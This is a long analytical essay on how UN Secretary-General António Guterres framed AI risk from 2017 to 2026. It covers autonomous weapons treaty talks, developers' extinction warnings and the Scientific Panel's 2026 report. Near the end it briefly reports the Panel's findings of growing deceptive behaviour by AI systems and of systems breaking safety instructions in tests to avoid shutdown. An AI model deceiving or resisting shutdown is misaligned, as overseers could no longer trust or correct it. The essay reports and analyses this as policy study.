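# How the UN Secretary-General has framed AI risk in speeches and statements since 2018

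## The office, the speeches and what framing means

António Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, became Secretary-General of the United Nations in January 2017, and his second five-year term ends on 31 December 2026. Over that decade, artificial intelligence (AI) became more prominent in his speeches. His first address to the UN General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a seat, had two sentences on AI. In his last, in September 2026, he called AI one of four "great tests of power", alongside war, climate change and inequality, according to The Korea Times' *UN chief says power has polarized the world*.

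The Secretary-General's warnings about AI cover five themes. Three are weapons that select and attack targets without human control, catastrophic harm of a kind that AI developers themselves say they fear, and the similarities between AI and nuclear weapons. The other two are human rights and the AI divide, meaning the gap between countries that have the computing power, data and skills for AI and those that do not. His office gives him a very large audience but almost no power to compel action.

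### What a Secretary-General can and cannot do

Articles 97 to 99 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, define the Secretary-General's role. Article 97 makes the Secretary-General the UN's chief administrative officer. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council, the fifteen-member body responsible for international peace and security. Under Article 98 the Secretary-General takes part in the meetings of the main UN organs, carries out the tasks they assign and reports to the Assembly every year on the organisation's work. Article 99 adds a political power by allowing the Secretary-General to bring to the Council's attention any matter that in his opinion may threaten international peace and security. The Council then decides whether and how to respond.

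These articles do not allow the Secretary-General to bind states or companies. The Security Council can impose obligations on states, though each of the five permanent members (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia and China) can veto them. The General Assembly can create UN bodies and approve the UN budget, but its resolutions do not oblige governments to regulate anything at home. A treaty binds only the states that join it. Guterres therefore needs others to adopt every rule he has proposed for AI.

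The Secretary-General's own powers are to convene, to report and to speak, and a speech to the Security Council on 18 July 2023 shows all three. The United Kingdom had called the meeting, the Council's first on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls from some states for a new UN agency, listed recommendations from a forthcoming policy brief and urged agreement that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. He told the Council he hoped member states would "debate these options and decide". The one step he announced on his own authority was to convene an advisory board of experts.

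He also controls little money. NDTV's *UN's Next Chief Faces Wars, Divisions, And An Empty Bank Account* reports that member states paid only 76.7 per cent of their regular dues for 2025, which left a record $1.57 billion unpaid at the end of the year. The United States and China, the two largest contributors, accounted for about 88 per cent of all arrears in April 2026, though both made large payments that September. These two countries are also home to most of the leading AI developers, and each can veto Security Council decisions and the choice of Secretary-General. A Secretary-General who wants international rules for AI therefore depends on them at nearly every step.

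By 4 December 2026, the Council had held ten straw polls without agreeing on a candidate to take office on 1 January 2027, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Massoud (2026) pointed out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?* that the Charter makes no provision for such a deadlock.

Words are thus a main instrument of the office, and the Secretary-General can use them without anyone's consent. They matter most for agenda-setting, which means influencing which issues governments and institutions take up rather than what they decide. How an issue is described also affects who takes it up. Governments that see AI chiefly as a weapons problem will send disarmament negotiators, while those that see it as a development problem will assign it to ministries with aid budgets.

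### Framing and its four parts

Communication scholars call this kind of description framing. The usual definition comes from Robert Entman's 1993 article *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm*. For Entman, to frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more prominent, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. One sentence can include several of these elements, and a text need not include all four. Any account of a complicated subject has to leave most of it out, so framing in this sense is not deception.

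Guterres used all four parts in one sentence when he opened a UN conference on AI in Geneva in July 2026: "No child should be a guinea pig for unregulated AI" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). The problem is in "guinea pig", which describes children who use AI as the subjects of an experiment. The cause is in "unregulated", where Guterres blames the absence of rules rather than careless companies, inattentive parents or the technology itself. "No child should" is the moral judgement, and it is absolute because it doesn't weigh benefits against harms. "Unregulated" also implies the remedy, since a harm caused by missing rules ought to be curable by introducing them.

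Separating the parts also makes it possible to check whether they fit together, and here they fit imperfectly. The complaint was about a lack of regulation, but the remedy Guterres went on to propose was a promise by companies, the AI Child Safety Pledge. Companies that signed would test their systems for child safety under independent oversight, keep them from generating sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to human help. The powers of his office explain the gap, since he can call for a pledge but cannot pass a law.

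He had framed the same facts differently a few minutes earlier. In a passage on the benefits of AI, he described the child as a pupil who keeps learning after school "with a tutor that never tires".

### The kinds of text and their audiences

His best-known text is the address he gives to presidents and prime ministers at the General Assembly each September, which presents the annual report required by Article 98. It has to cover every crisis of the year, so AI gets a passage at most, and that passage has to be quotable. In 2024 he asked whether AI was taking the world to "more freedom or more conflict", and *It's upon us to make AI a force for good* (2024), in the Kenyan newspaper The Star, quoted the line.

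His briefings to the Security Council, which is responsible for peace and security, are narrower and tend to lead with weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. At a debate on 24 November 2026 he named three risks: military use, AI-driven falsehoods and an "uncontrolled race" for the technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*. He also addresses audiences outside the Council. In the same speech he insisted that accountability must extend to AI companies, which have no seat there, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) recorded.

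Guterres's audiences at summits and conferences include engineers, executives and regulators. In the early years, he usually began with the good news. When he opened the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, in November 2018, he started with what UN agencies were already doing with new technology (Packt Hub, 2018). The following May, Guterres (2019) again put the benefits first in *Secretary-General's message for Third Artificial Intelligence for Good Summit*, mentioning better health care and faster growth before lost privacy and widening inequality. By November 2026, the UN and Barbados were hosting a summit on safety alone. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports his remarks there.

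Press remarks are shorter and less guarded, and they reach the public through the news agencies. Policy papers are long, dry and meant for the officials who negotiate texts. Of the three early papers that matter here, the Strategy on New Technologies of September 2018 was mainly guidance for the UN's own staff. The Roadmap for Digital Cooperation followed in June 2020. In *Our Common Agenda*, a September 2021 report on the future of international cooperation, Guterres proposed a global agreement on digital technology.

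Speechwriters and policy staff draft most of this material. The Secretary-General delivers the speeches and answers for them, but not every word necessarily reflects his personal conviction. He can also depart from the draft when he speaks. The prepared text of his 2017 address, *Address to the General Assembly* (United Nations, 2017), is marked "check against delivery". It says that people who think that violating human rights is necessary to defeat terrorism "have lost the war". In the hall he softened this to "might have lost the war", and he added that another hurricane, Maria, was "already on its way". *We are a World in Pieces* (Guterres, 2017), the English text distributed by the news agency IPS the same day, lacks his demand that Myanmar recognise the right of refugees to return.

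### The 2017 address and its later versions

That speech, on 19 September 2017, is the baseline for his later statements on AI. Guterres (2017) organised *Secretary-General's Address to the General Assembly* around seven "threats and tests", starting with nuclear weapons. AI came under the sixth, "the dark side of innovation", after cyberwar and the dark web and before genetic engineering. In the UN's English version, he calls AI "a game changer" that can "boost development and transform lives in spectacular fashion" but may also have "a dramatic impact on labour markets" and on "global security and the very fabric of societies".

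Of Entman's four parts, Guterres stated the problem most clearly, as AI's effects on jobs, security and social cohesion. The cause is that governments and international organisations are "simply not prepared". The moral judgement is faint, little more than a wish that people handle such breakthroughs responsibly. As a remedy he asked for "strategic thinking, ethical reflection and regulation", and offered the UN as a place to talk. The address does not mention autonomous weapons or compare AI with the nuclear danger it opens with. He complained of unequal access to the benefits of innovation under a different heading, without mentioning AI.

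He had already addressed the subject three months earlier, in a video message to a summit on AI in Geneva. The text in the summit's proceedings, ITU (2017), covers human rights, privacy, the labour market and the risk that developing countries would be "left behind".

Guterres has returned to the 2017 passage several times, and the wording shifts. In Geneva in July 2026 he introduced it with "and I quote", then repeated the UN's English version word for word. But he gave the 2017 address in three languages, and the lines on AI were in French. He called AI *une nouvelle donnée*, a new factor, which is milder than the English version's "game changer". Where the English has "global security", he said *la société mondiale*, global society. The prepared text has the same French, so he did not misspeak. *Société* and *sécurité* are easy to confuse, and a slip in drafting or translation seems likely,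 though it is unclear which version came first. The difference matters because security is the part of the 2017 warning that his later speeches emphasized most, and the evidence that he mentioned it in 2017 is a translation. *Secretary-General's Address to the General Assembly*, on the website of UNRCCA, a UN office for Central Asia, gives the all-English text below the delivered one.

Guterres gave a looser version in his 2023 Security Council speech. He recalled telling the Assembly that AI "would have a dramatic impact" on sustainable development, work and the social fabric. Changing "may" to "would" makes the earlier remark sound more like a forecast. Development, a hoped-for benefit in 2017, is now listed among the areas AI would affect. The list omits security, even though he was addressing the Security Council, and in that respect the paraphrase is closer to the French.

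News reports add to these differences, even when the UN itself publishes them. *From AI to 'killer robots'*, Johnson's article for the UN's news service, describes the 2017 address as "an early call for AI controls", though the address's request for regulation also covered cyber threats and genetic engineering. The article describes killer robots as "already the norm" on the battlefield, a claim that does not appear in the official text of the Geneva speech. It also gives private investment in AI infrastructure as $500 trillion, whereas Guterres said it approached half a trillion. Official transcripts are safer sources where they exist.

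Guterres has said that only two other leaders mentioned AI at the Assembly in 2017. He said so in his September 2023 address, which The Washington Times (2023) covered, and again in Geneva in 2026. The count is his own, so it deserves some caution.

### The bodies, the agreements and the main statements

Several institutions recur in his speeches, some of which he could create himself. In July 2018 he set up a High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which he described in that year's Assembly address as "a dialogue platform for all key actors" (reproduced in Digital Watch's *References to digital policy made by the UN Secretary General*, 2021). In October 2023 he convened the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts, to propose options for governing the technology.

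The rest required action by governments. In September 2024, member states adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad statement of commitments, and with it the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The General Assembly later established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to every member state. Delegates launched the Dialogue in New York in September 2025 (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*), and its first full session took place in Geneva in July 2026.

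Some older bodies appear too. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, organises the AI for Good summits. States agreed a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021 at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. They discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Guterres has mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as a model for an AI agency.

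His main statements on AI since 2018, policy papers included, are these:

| Date | Venue | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | Policy paper | Strategy on New Technologies |
| 25 September 2018 | General Assembly, New York | Annual address |
| November 2018 | Web Summit, Lisbon | Opening ceremony |
| 28 May 2019 | AI for Good Summit | Message to the third summit |
| June 2020 | Policy paper | Roadmap for Digital Cooperation |
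| September 2021 | Report to the General Assembly | *Our Common Agenda* |
| 18 July 2023 | Security Council, New York | First Council debate on AI |
| 19 September 2023 | General Assembly, New York | Annual address |
| September 2024 | General Assembly, New York | Annual address |
| 19 December 2024 | Security Council, New York | Meeting on AI |
| 24 September 2025 | Security Council, New York | Open debate on AI |
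| 25 September 2025 | UN headquarters, New York | Launch of the Global Dialogue |
| 6 July 2026 | Geneva | First session of the Global Dialogue |
| 22 September 2026 | General Assembly, New York | Farewell address |
| 23 November 2026 | Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety | Summit co-hosted by the UN and Barbados |
| 24 November 2026 | Security Council, New York | Open debate on conflict resolution and technological change |

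## Autonomous weapons: the earliest warning and the call for a ban

Guterres left autonomous weapons out of his 2017 address, but fourteen months later he wanted international law to ban them. They were the first specific danger from AI for which he proposed a specific remedy. Diplomats call them lethal autonomous weapons systems. After a person activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets by matching what its sensors detect against characteristics set in advance, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The person who activated it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. A drone that a pilot steers and fires remotely is not an autonomous weapon, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

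### The formula and its variations

Guterres first condemned autonomous weapons before the General Assembly on 25 September 2018. According to the text published by the United Nations, he said the "prospect of machines with the discretion and power to take human life" was "morally repugnant". He warned of new arms races and welcomed ten possible guiding principles that a group of government experts had drafted in Geneva the month before, but he did not ask for a ban.

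Guterres used the full formula six weeks later at the Web Summit in Lisbon, adding "politically unacceptable" and saying that international law should ban such machines. The UN published the speech as *Machines with Power, Discretion to Take Human Life Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant*. In March 2019 Michael Møller, head of the UN's Geneva office, read the expert group a message from Guterres, *Meeting of the Group of Governmental Experts* (Møller, 2019), in which Guterres repeated the formula and noted that he had used it "on a number of occasions".

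The two judgements have hardly changed since, but the machines he applied them to and the action he asked for have:

| Date | Which machines | What he asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2018 | Those with "discretion and power to take human life" | More work to build trust |
| 5 November 2018 | Those with "the power and the discretion to take human lives" | A ban by international law |
| 25 March 2019 | Those that take lives "without human involvement" | A prohibition, its form left to states |
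| 18 July 2023 | Those "without human control or oversight" | A treaty, with talks concluded by 2026 |
| 12 May 2025 | Those that take lives "without human control" | A treaty concluded by 2026 |
| 6 July 2026 | Those that kill "without human control and judgment" | A ban by international law, no date given |
| 16 November 2026 | "Autonomous weapon systems" | A move towards negotiating a treaty |
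| 24 November 2026 | Those that take lives "without human control" | The urgent launch of negotiations |

The changes in the middle column affect what a ban would cover. The Lisbon speech set no explicit condition, though "discretion" suggests one. In an interview the same day, Guterres specified machines that kill "without human control" (Bugge 2018, for Reuters). The 2019 message referred to human "involvement", a weak requirement because a soldier who switches a weapon on is involved in what it does next. "Control" requires more, and "control and judgment" more still, so a government could accept the 2019 wording and still reject that of July 2026.

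In Geneva in July 2026, Guterres also adopted a blunter name for the weapons, "killer robots", with the words "Let us call them what they are". The phrase does not appear in his 2018 speeches, the 2019 message or the 2023 Council speech, although campaigners used it and the UN's own news service put it in headlines, including that of *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* (2025). The name is easy to remember, but it suggests a mechanical soldier, while the weapons at issue are mostly drones and other systems whose autonomy cannot be seen from the outside.

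### From a prospect to the battlefield

In 2018 Guterres warned of autonomous weapons as a "prospect". On 24 November 2026 he told the Security Council that today's wars had become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting. He said AI was increasing autonomy in military work from intelligence gathering to target selection, and that algorithms were reportedly shaping more and more life-and-death decisions. According to Xinhua, he also said the line between civilian and military technology was blurring, and he called the integration of AI into nuclear command systems a recipe for catastrophe. Yeni Şafak reported that he proposed direct communication channels between countries to reduce the risk of miscalculation.

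Much of this passage concerns software that proposes a target for an officer to approve, which falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon because a person still decides. A ban on autonomous weapons could leave such software in use, even where the officer has only seconds to approve its choices and so has only nominal control. It is also hard to establish how far fully autonomous weapons have spread. Anews notes that public information often does not show how involved a human was in a particular attack. Activists quoted in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by Mint, say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but not yet on a large scale.

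### The moral, legal and practical claims

Guterres's moral claim is that some decisions must stay human, "none more than taking a human life", as he said in July 2026. In Lisbon he had readily accepted that machines do many things better than people, including medical diagnosis, so his objection does not depend on how well they perform and would apply even to a weapon that never hit a civilian by mistake.

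Guterres's formula doesn't explain why autonomous weapons are repugnant, and people who don't already find them so need a reason. Nataša Pirc Musar, the president of Slovenia, came closer to giving one at a Council debate in September 2025. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* summarises her argument that soldiers can commit terrible acts but some later feel guilt, whereas an algorithm has no conscience and nobody can beg it for mercy. The formula also doesn't address the opposing moral argument that, if autonomous weapons turned out to make fewer errors than frightened or exhausted soldiers, a rule that kept humans in charge would lead to more civilian deaths.

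"Politically unacceptable" is a different kind of statement because it concerns what governments will tolerate. In the 2019 message, he supported it by appealing to the states' own positions, saying he knew of "no State or armed force in favour" of fully autonomous weapons that take human life. But a government gives up little by disapproving of a weapon that no treaty restricts, and it could share the sentiment and still oppose binding rules.

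The legal claim starts from international humanitarian law, which requires warring parties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. In 2018 Guterres said that machines able to select and destroy targets on their own would make it very difficult to guarantee respect for this law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and monitors these rules, has given a more precise reason, which is that users cannot reliably predict or limit what such weapons will do.

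The rest of the legal claim is about accountability. In 2019 Guterres quoted one of the experts' guiding principles, that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". He put it more plainly in July 2026, when he said in a passage about chatbots and abuse images that when a child is harmed the answer must never be "the algorithm did it". In November he used the same words about civilians killed in war, as both Yeni Şafak and ABC Color's *Guterres exige control humano sobre la IA* (2026) reported. In July he was addressing companies that put products within a child's reach, whereas in war the excuse would come mainly from armies and governments. He also told technology companies in November that they might bear legal responsibility when their products contribute to violations.

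The line is effective partly because hardly anyone would defend the opposite, but it is an incomplete argument for a treaty. If the law already holds people responsible whatever the algorithm did, the remedy is to enforce that law. New rules become necessary if responsibility cannot be established in practice, for instance because a commander could not have foreseen the strike and nobody can determine why the system chose that target. Supporters of a treaty do make this argument, but the line does not include it.

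The practical argument for a ban is that autonomous weapons will spread. In November 2026 Guterres said that autonomous military capabilities were within reach of armed groups as well as states. Shortly before, the UN human rights office had warned that autonomous weapons that target people could become more accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibited them. Armed groups do not sign treaties, but a ban could reduce what they buy, capture or copy by limiting what states produce. However, Guterres had said in July that the battlefield systems use "the same models and chips" as civilian AI, and states would find it hard to cut off a supply that runs through ordinary commerce. The spread of these weapons is therefore a good reason to act quickly, but a treaty between states might not contain them.

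### A treaty by 2026

When Guterres first called for a ban, he was sceptical about treaties. He said in the Lisbon speech that in most areas of technology, by the time governments have prepared, approved and ratified a convention, "everything is already very different". He preferred the UN to serve as a platform where governments, companies and scientists could agree on codes of conduct, although he accepted that some areas needed international law. In 2019 he noted that some states wanted new law and others wanted political guidelines, and he left it to them to narrow the difference.

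By July 2023 Guterres had settled on a legally binding instrument, either a new treaty or a protocol to an existing one. He told the Security Council that his policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace* would call for negotiations "to be concluded by 2026". The instrument would prohibit systems that no human controls or oversees "and which cannot be used in compliance with" humanitarian law. The "and" is ambiguous. If it adds a second condition, the ban covers only weapons that nobody could use lawfully anyway. If it describes all weapons without human control, the ban is much wider, but it assumes that none of them can be used lawfully, which opponents dispute.

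He kept to the date for two years. In May 2025 he called for "the conclusion of a legally binding instrument by 2026" in a video message, *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’*, and that September he told the Council he wanted it "by next year" (UN News, 2025). Some accounts from November 2026 describe the deadline more loosely. Mint, for example, reported that he had set 2026 as the date for launching negotiations, which makes the shortfall look smaller than it was. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, recalled that he had wanted the instrument negotiated and concluded by the end of 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

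These discussions took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. Its parties had agreed the guiding principles of 2018 and 2019, which Guterres in 2023 called an entry point for wider rules on AI. The principles are not a treaty and prohibit nothing. The Convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block a proposal.

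The General Assembly votes by majority, and support there is broad. In October 2026, 163 of the UN's 193 members backed a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument, according to an ICRC statement that Anews quoted. The vote took place in the First Committee, which handles disarmament. But the resolution cannot bind the Convention's parties, and at least 35 of the states that backed it are not parties and have no say in the Convention's decisions.

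The Convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The expert group had already reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding one. In a video message on the opening day, Guterres asked delegates to "move towards negotiating" an instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*. This request was more modest than an outright ban by a fixed date and closer to the position of the ICRC, which wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. The ICRC and the UN had jointly called for bans and restrictions in August, according to Fortune's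 *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026).

About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported, citing Reuters. Diplomats said Russian procedural objections had forced the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), and delegates spent the last night arguing over a few words. They finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

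The parties agreed for the first time to produce a text, with a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The expert group will draft it and recommend its legal form. According to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*, Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, said states would decide only at the end whether the text would be binding, non-binding or a mixture of the two. He and Nakamitsu both called the mandate a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots criticised a "watered-down mandate". A diplomat whose country favours new law told reporters that the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse.

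Three days later, with five weeks left in his term, Guterres asked the Security Council for negotiations to begin urgently. He had wanted states to finish them by then.

### The case against a treaty

Some governments doubt that new law is needed. At the Council debate on 24 November, the Russian ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said that international humanitarian law and the responsibility of states "remain as relevant as ever" despite technological change, according to TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*. His remarks were general, but they fit Russia's resistance in Geneva. Supporters of a treaty agree that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but answer that it does not specify how much control a human must keep. They add that states have supplemented general rules with specific ones before, as they did for blinding lasers. This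 reply is strong because the Convention exists to make such additions.

Another difficulty is that states have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, as Scoop's *‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant’* (2025) pointed out. Guterres's changing phrases illustrate the problem, because "involvement", "oversight", "control" and "judgment" would each cover a different set of weapons. Still, negotiators normally settle definitions during talks, and the expert group's consensus on the elements of an instrument suggests that definitions were not the main obstacle in November.

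Military advantage probably matters more. Russia and the United States are among the leading developers of AI weapons and want fewer restrictions on building them, according to Mint. Guterres warned in 2018 that such weapons could set off arms races and make escalation harder to avoid. On this view, an advantage lasts only until a rival matches it, and both sides are then less safe. That is a reason for mutual restraint, but it persuades a government only if it trusts its rivals to comply. Compliance would be hard to check, since the difference between a remotely operated drone and an autonomous one may lie entirely in the software.

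Supporters could avoid the consensus rule by negotiating outside the Convention, and InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officers want states to prepare for that. ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) reports that India wants to keep the matter within the Convention, and that it told the Council that responsibility for these weapons must always rest with humans. A treaty made outside the Convention could be stricter and might come sooner, but it would not bind Russia, the United States or Israel unless they chose to join.

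## Catastrophic risk and the appeal to developers' own warnings

Guterres condemned autonomous weapons as his own moral judgement, but he started by relaying other people's warnings when he addressed the broader danger that AI could cause catastrophic harm. On 12 June 2023, he met reporters in New York to launch a policy brief on hate and lies online, but he opened with generative AI, which produces text and images on request (*Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, Guterres, 2023). He said the alarm bells over it were "deafening" and "loudest from the developers who designed it". These scientists and experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on a par with the risk of nuclear war", and he said the world had to take their warnings seriously.

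### The statement behind the remark

Guterres did not name the warning he had in mind, but his words fit a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, had published two weeks earlier. Its signatories, who included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority alongside" other dangers to society as a whole, such as "pandemics and nuclear war".

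The signatories asked governments to prioritize a risk, without giving a probability, a date or an account of how extinction would happen. Guterres turned their request into a claim about the size of the danger. He changed "alongside", in a list of priorities, to "on a par with", and a "risk" to a "threat" that experts had "declared". Someone who thought extinction from AI very unlikely could still have signed the original, on the grounds that even a small chance of losing everyone deserves attention, but could not have signed Guterres's version.

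Guterres also omitted the statement's reference to pandemics and compared AI only to nuclear war. He replaced "extinction" with "existential", a wider term that also covers a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He credited the warning to the developers, although many of the signatories were academics who had never built such a system.

The same day, Massoud's article *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'* attributed the developers' warning to Guterres himself. It quotes his full sentence further down, but someone who read only the headline would have thought the claim was his own.

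Guterres gave his own view only when reporters questioned him. James Bays of Al Jazeera pointed out that Guterres had quoted experts on the risk and asked for his own assessment. Guterres replied, in *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders towards United Nations Code*, that the opportunities were immense, but that the "possible removal of human agency" was for him "the central question". He said that he took "these testimonies" seriously and that everything possible had to be done to avoid creating "a monster that nobody will be able to control". He described the danger as people losing the power to decide, which is also his objection to autonomous weapons, and did not say that he expected extinction.

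### Assertion and attribution

Five weeks later Guterres told the Security Council that terrorists, criminals or states could use AI to cause "horrific levels of death and destruction". He said that some systems could create security risks by accident, and cited social media as a precedent, since its designers had meant to connect people but others now used it to incite violence. He called malfunctioning systems "another huge area of concern". He made these claims in his own voice, but he attributed the largest claim in the speech, that "potentially catastrophic and existential risks lie ahead", to warnings from AI's "creators themselves".

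This division was sensible for an official who did not work on AI. He had evidence for at least milder forms of the dangers he asserted. He told the Council that AI-enabled cyberattacks were already hitting infrastructure and the UN's own peacekeeping operations. For existential risk, he had only the warnings of people who knew the technology better than he did.

In the sentence after he cited the developers' warning, Guterres extended the duty to act to everyone in the room, saying that anyone who failed to act on "these risks" would be "derelict" in their duty to present and future generations. Later in the speech he stated the risk himself, without attributing it to developers. He said the Charter's concern for succeeding generations gave the UN a clear mandate to deal with long-term global risks, and that "AI poses just such a risk". The Charter's preamble does mention succeeding generations,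 but it refers to saving them from war.

He also told the Council that AI's designers "have no idea where their stunning technological breakthrough may lead". If so, it is odd to rely on them to predict its effects. Engineers who cannot predict a system's behaviour still have good reason to worry about it, but they can support only a claim that the outcome is uncertain, which is weaker than a claim that existential risks lie ahead.

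In later speeches Guterres used the word "existential" without attributing it to AI developers. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024 he spoke of serious, even existential threats from runaway climate change and from AI developed without guardrails. A year later he told the same meeting that "the second area of existential concern is ungoverned artificial intelligence", according to the text published by the World Economic Forum (2025). In December 2024 he told the Security Council that humanity's fate must not be left to an algorithm, and he returned to the theme there in September 2025, according to UN News' *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (2025). He also said at the September meeting that the window to shape AI was closing.

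| Date | What he said himself | What he attributed to others |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2023 | AI must not become an uncontrollable "monster" | Developers and scientists: AI is an "existential threat" |
| 18 July 2023 | Malicious use could kill on a huge scale; AI is a long-term global risk | AI's creators: "catastrophic and existential risks" |
| January 2025 | "Ungoverned" AI is an "existential concern" | No one, for this claim |
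| 6 July 2026 | Some lines, "once crossed, cannot be uncrossed" | "The science": warnings about speed, power and truth |
| 16 September 2026 | "Runaway" AI is one of "three existential threats" | Those building AI: development is outpacing understanding |
| 22 September 2026 | The danger is "technology without accountability" | Those building AI: the same warning |

Guterres's claim became more strongly worded but vaguer. In 2023 he used "existential" as shorthand for a statement about human extinction. In September 2026 he listed three existential threats: AI, the climate crisis and "the intolerable deepening of inequalities". Inequality ruins lives and destabilises countries, but hardly anyone expects it to cause human extinction. By then Guterres was using the word for any problem grave enough to threaten the way people live, so his statement that AI is an existential threat is not evidence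 that he had come to share the signatories' fear.

The words "ungoverned" and "runaway" also shifted the blame from AI itself to the lack of control over it, which implied that governance was the remedy. The developers' warning was less reassuring, because some of them doubted that anyone knew how to control a sufficiently capable system, even with rules.

### A new witness: the Scientific Panel

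Developers are not independent sources on AI risk, because they sell the product they are warning about. In February 2026 Guterres presented an alternative, the Scientific Panel, which member states had asked for in the Pact for the Future. In *Press Conference by Secretary-General António Guterres at United Nations Headquarters*, he said that more than 2,600 people had applied and that he had sent the General Assembly a list of 40. He said they would help the world separate "science from slop" and would all be "independent of any government, company, or institution".

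The Panel is less independent of the UN itself. Guterres chose the nominees he put to the Assembly. Three UN organisations supply the Panel's secretariat, and his envoy, Amandeep Gill, coordinates it. Guterres therefore helped assemble the body whose authority he later cited. None of this shows that he influenced its findings, and he left the co-chairs to present its first report.

The change of source was also smaller than it looked, because Bengio, one of the Panel's two co-chairs, had signed the 2023 statement. The other co-chair, Maria Ressa, is a journalist. The two sources differ in procedure. The 2023 signatories only had to agree on one sentence, while Ressa told reporters that the Panel included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

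The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* quotes Bengio as saying that evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems was growing, and that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". The Panel reported that the complexity of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* recounts that the Panel found "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own to reach a goal, would follow instructions. The Panel also noted that some systems had broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down.

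The lack of a guarantee is different from a forecast of harm. Regulators approve new drugs and aircraft once the evidence is good enough, even though science cannot guarantee that these will never kill anyone either. The Panel's finding is a reason for restraint only if developers must show that a system is safe before releasing it. Guterres accepts that requirement for products that children use. For the most capable systems, he has asked for common tests without saying who must prove what. The Panel did argue against waiting for proof of serious harm, because by the time such proof exists, it may be too late to act on it. The Panel called this the "evidence dilemma."

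Guterres drew a milder conclusion in his remarks introducing the report (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). His "single lesson" was that if AI keeps advancing without shared rules, governments and people will have less and less say in what happens. This warning is about losing influence, and it would hold even if no AI system ever harmed anyone. He also said, "We can no longer say we did not know", which treats the science as more settled than a preliminary report can make it.

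Five days later in Geneva, Guterres told the first Global Dialogue that "the science carries three warnings", about speed, power and truth. He did not use the words "existential" or "catastrophic" in the speech. Ressa had also summed up the report in three points. Her first two, that the pace was not slowing and that power was concentrating, match his. Her third was that "control is not guaranteed", while Guterres warned instead about the spread of convincing lies.

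He still touched on control. When discussing speed, he said that AI systems were making choices "with less and less human oversight", and near the end he said that this might be the last generation able to set the terms on which people and machines coexist. But he left out the Panel's starkest line, although Johnson included it in a timeline for the UN's news service. The Secretary-General may have left it out because of his audience. The Dialogue depended on the goodwill of governments that mostly have no advanced AI industry, and for them being excluded from the technology is a more immediate grievance than losing control of it.

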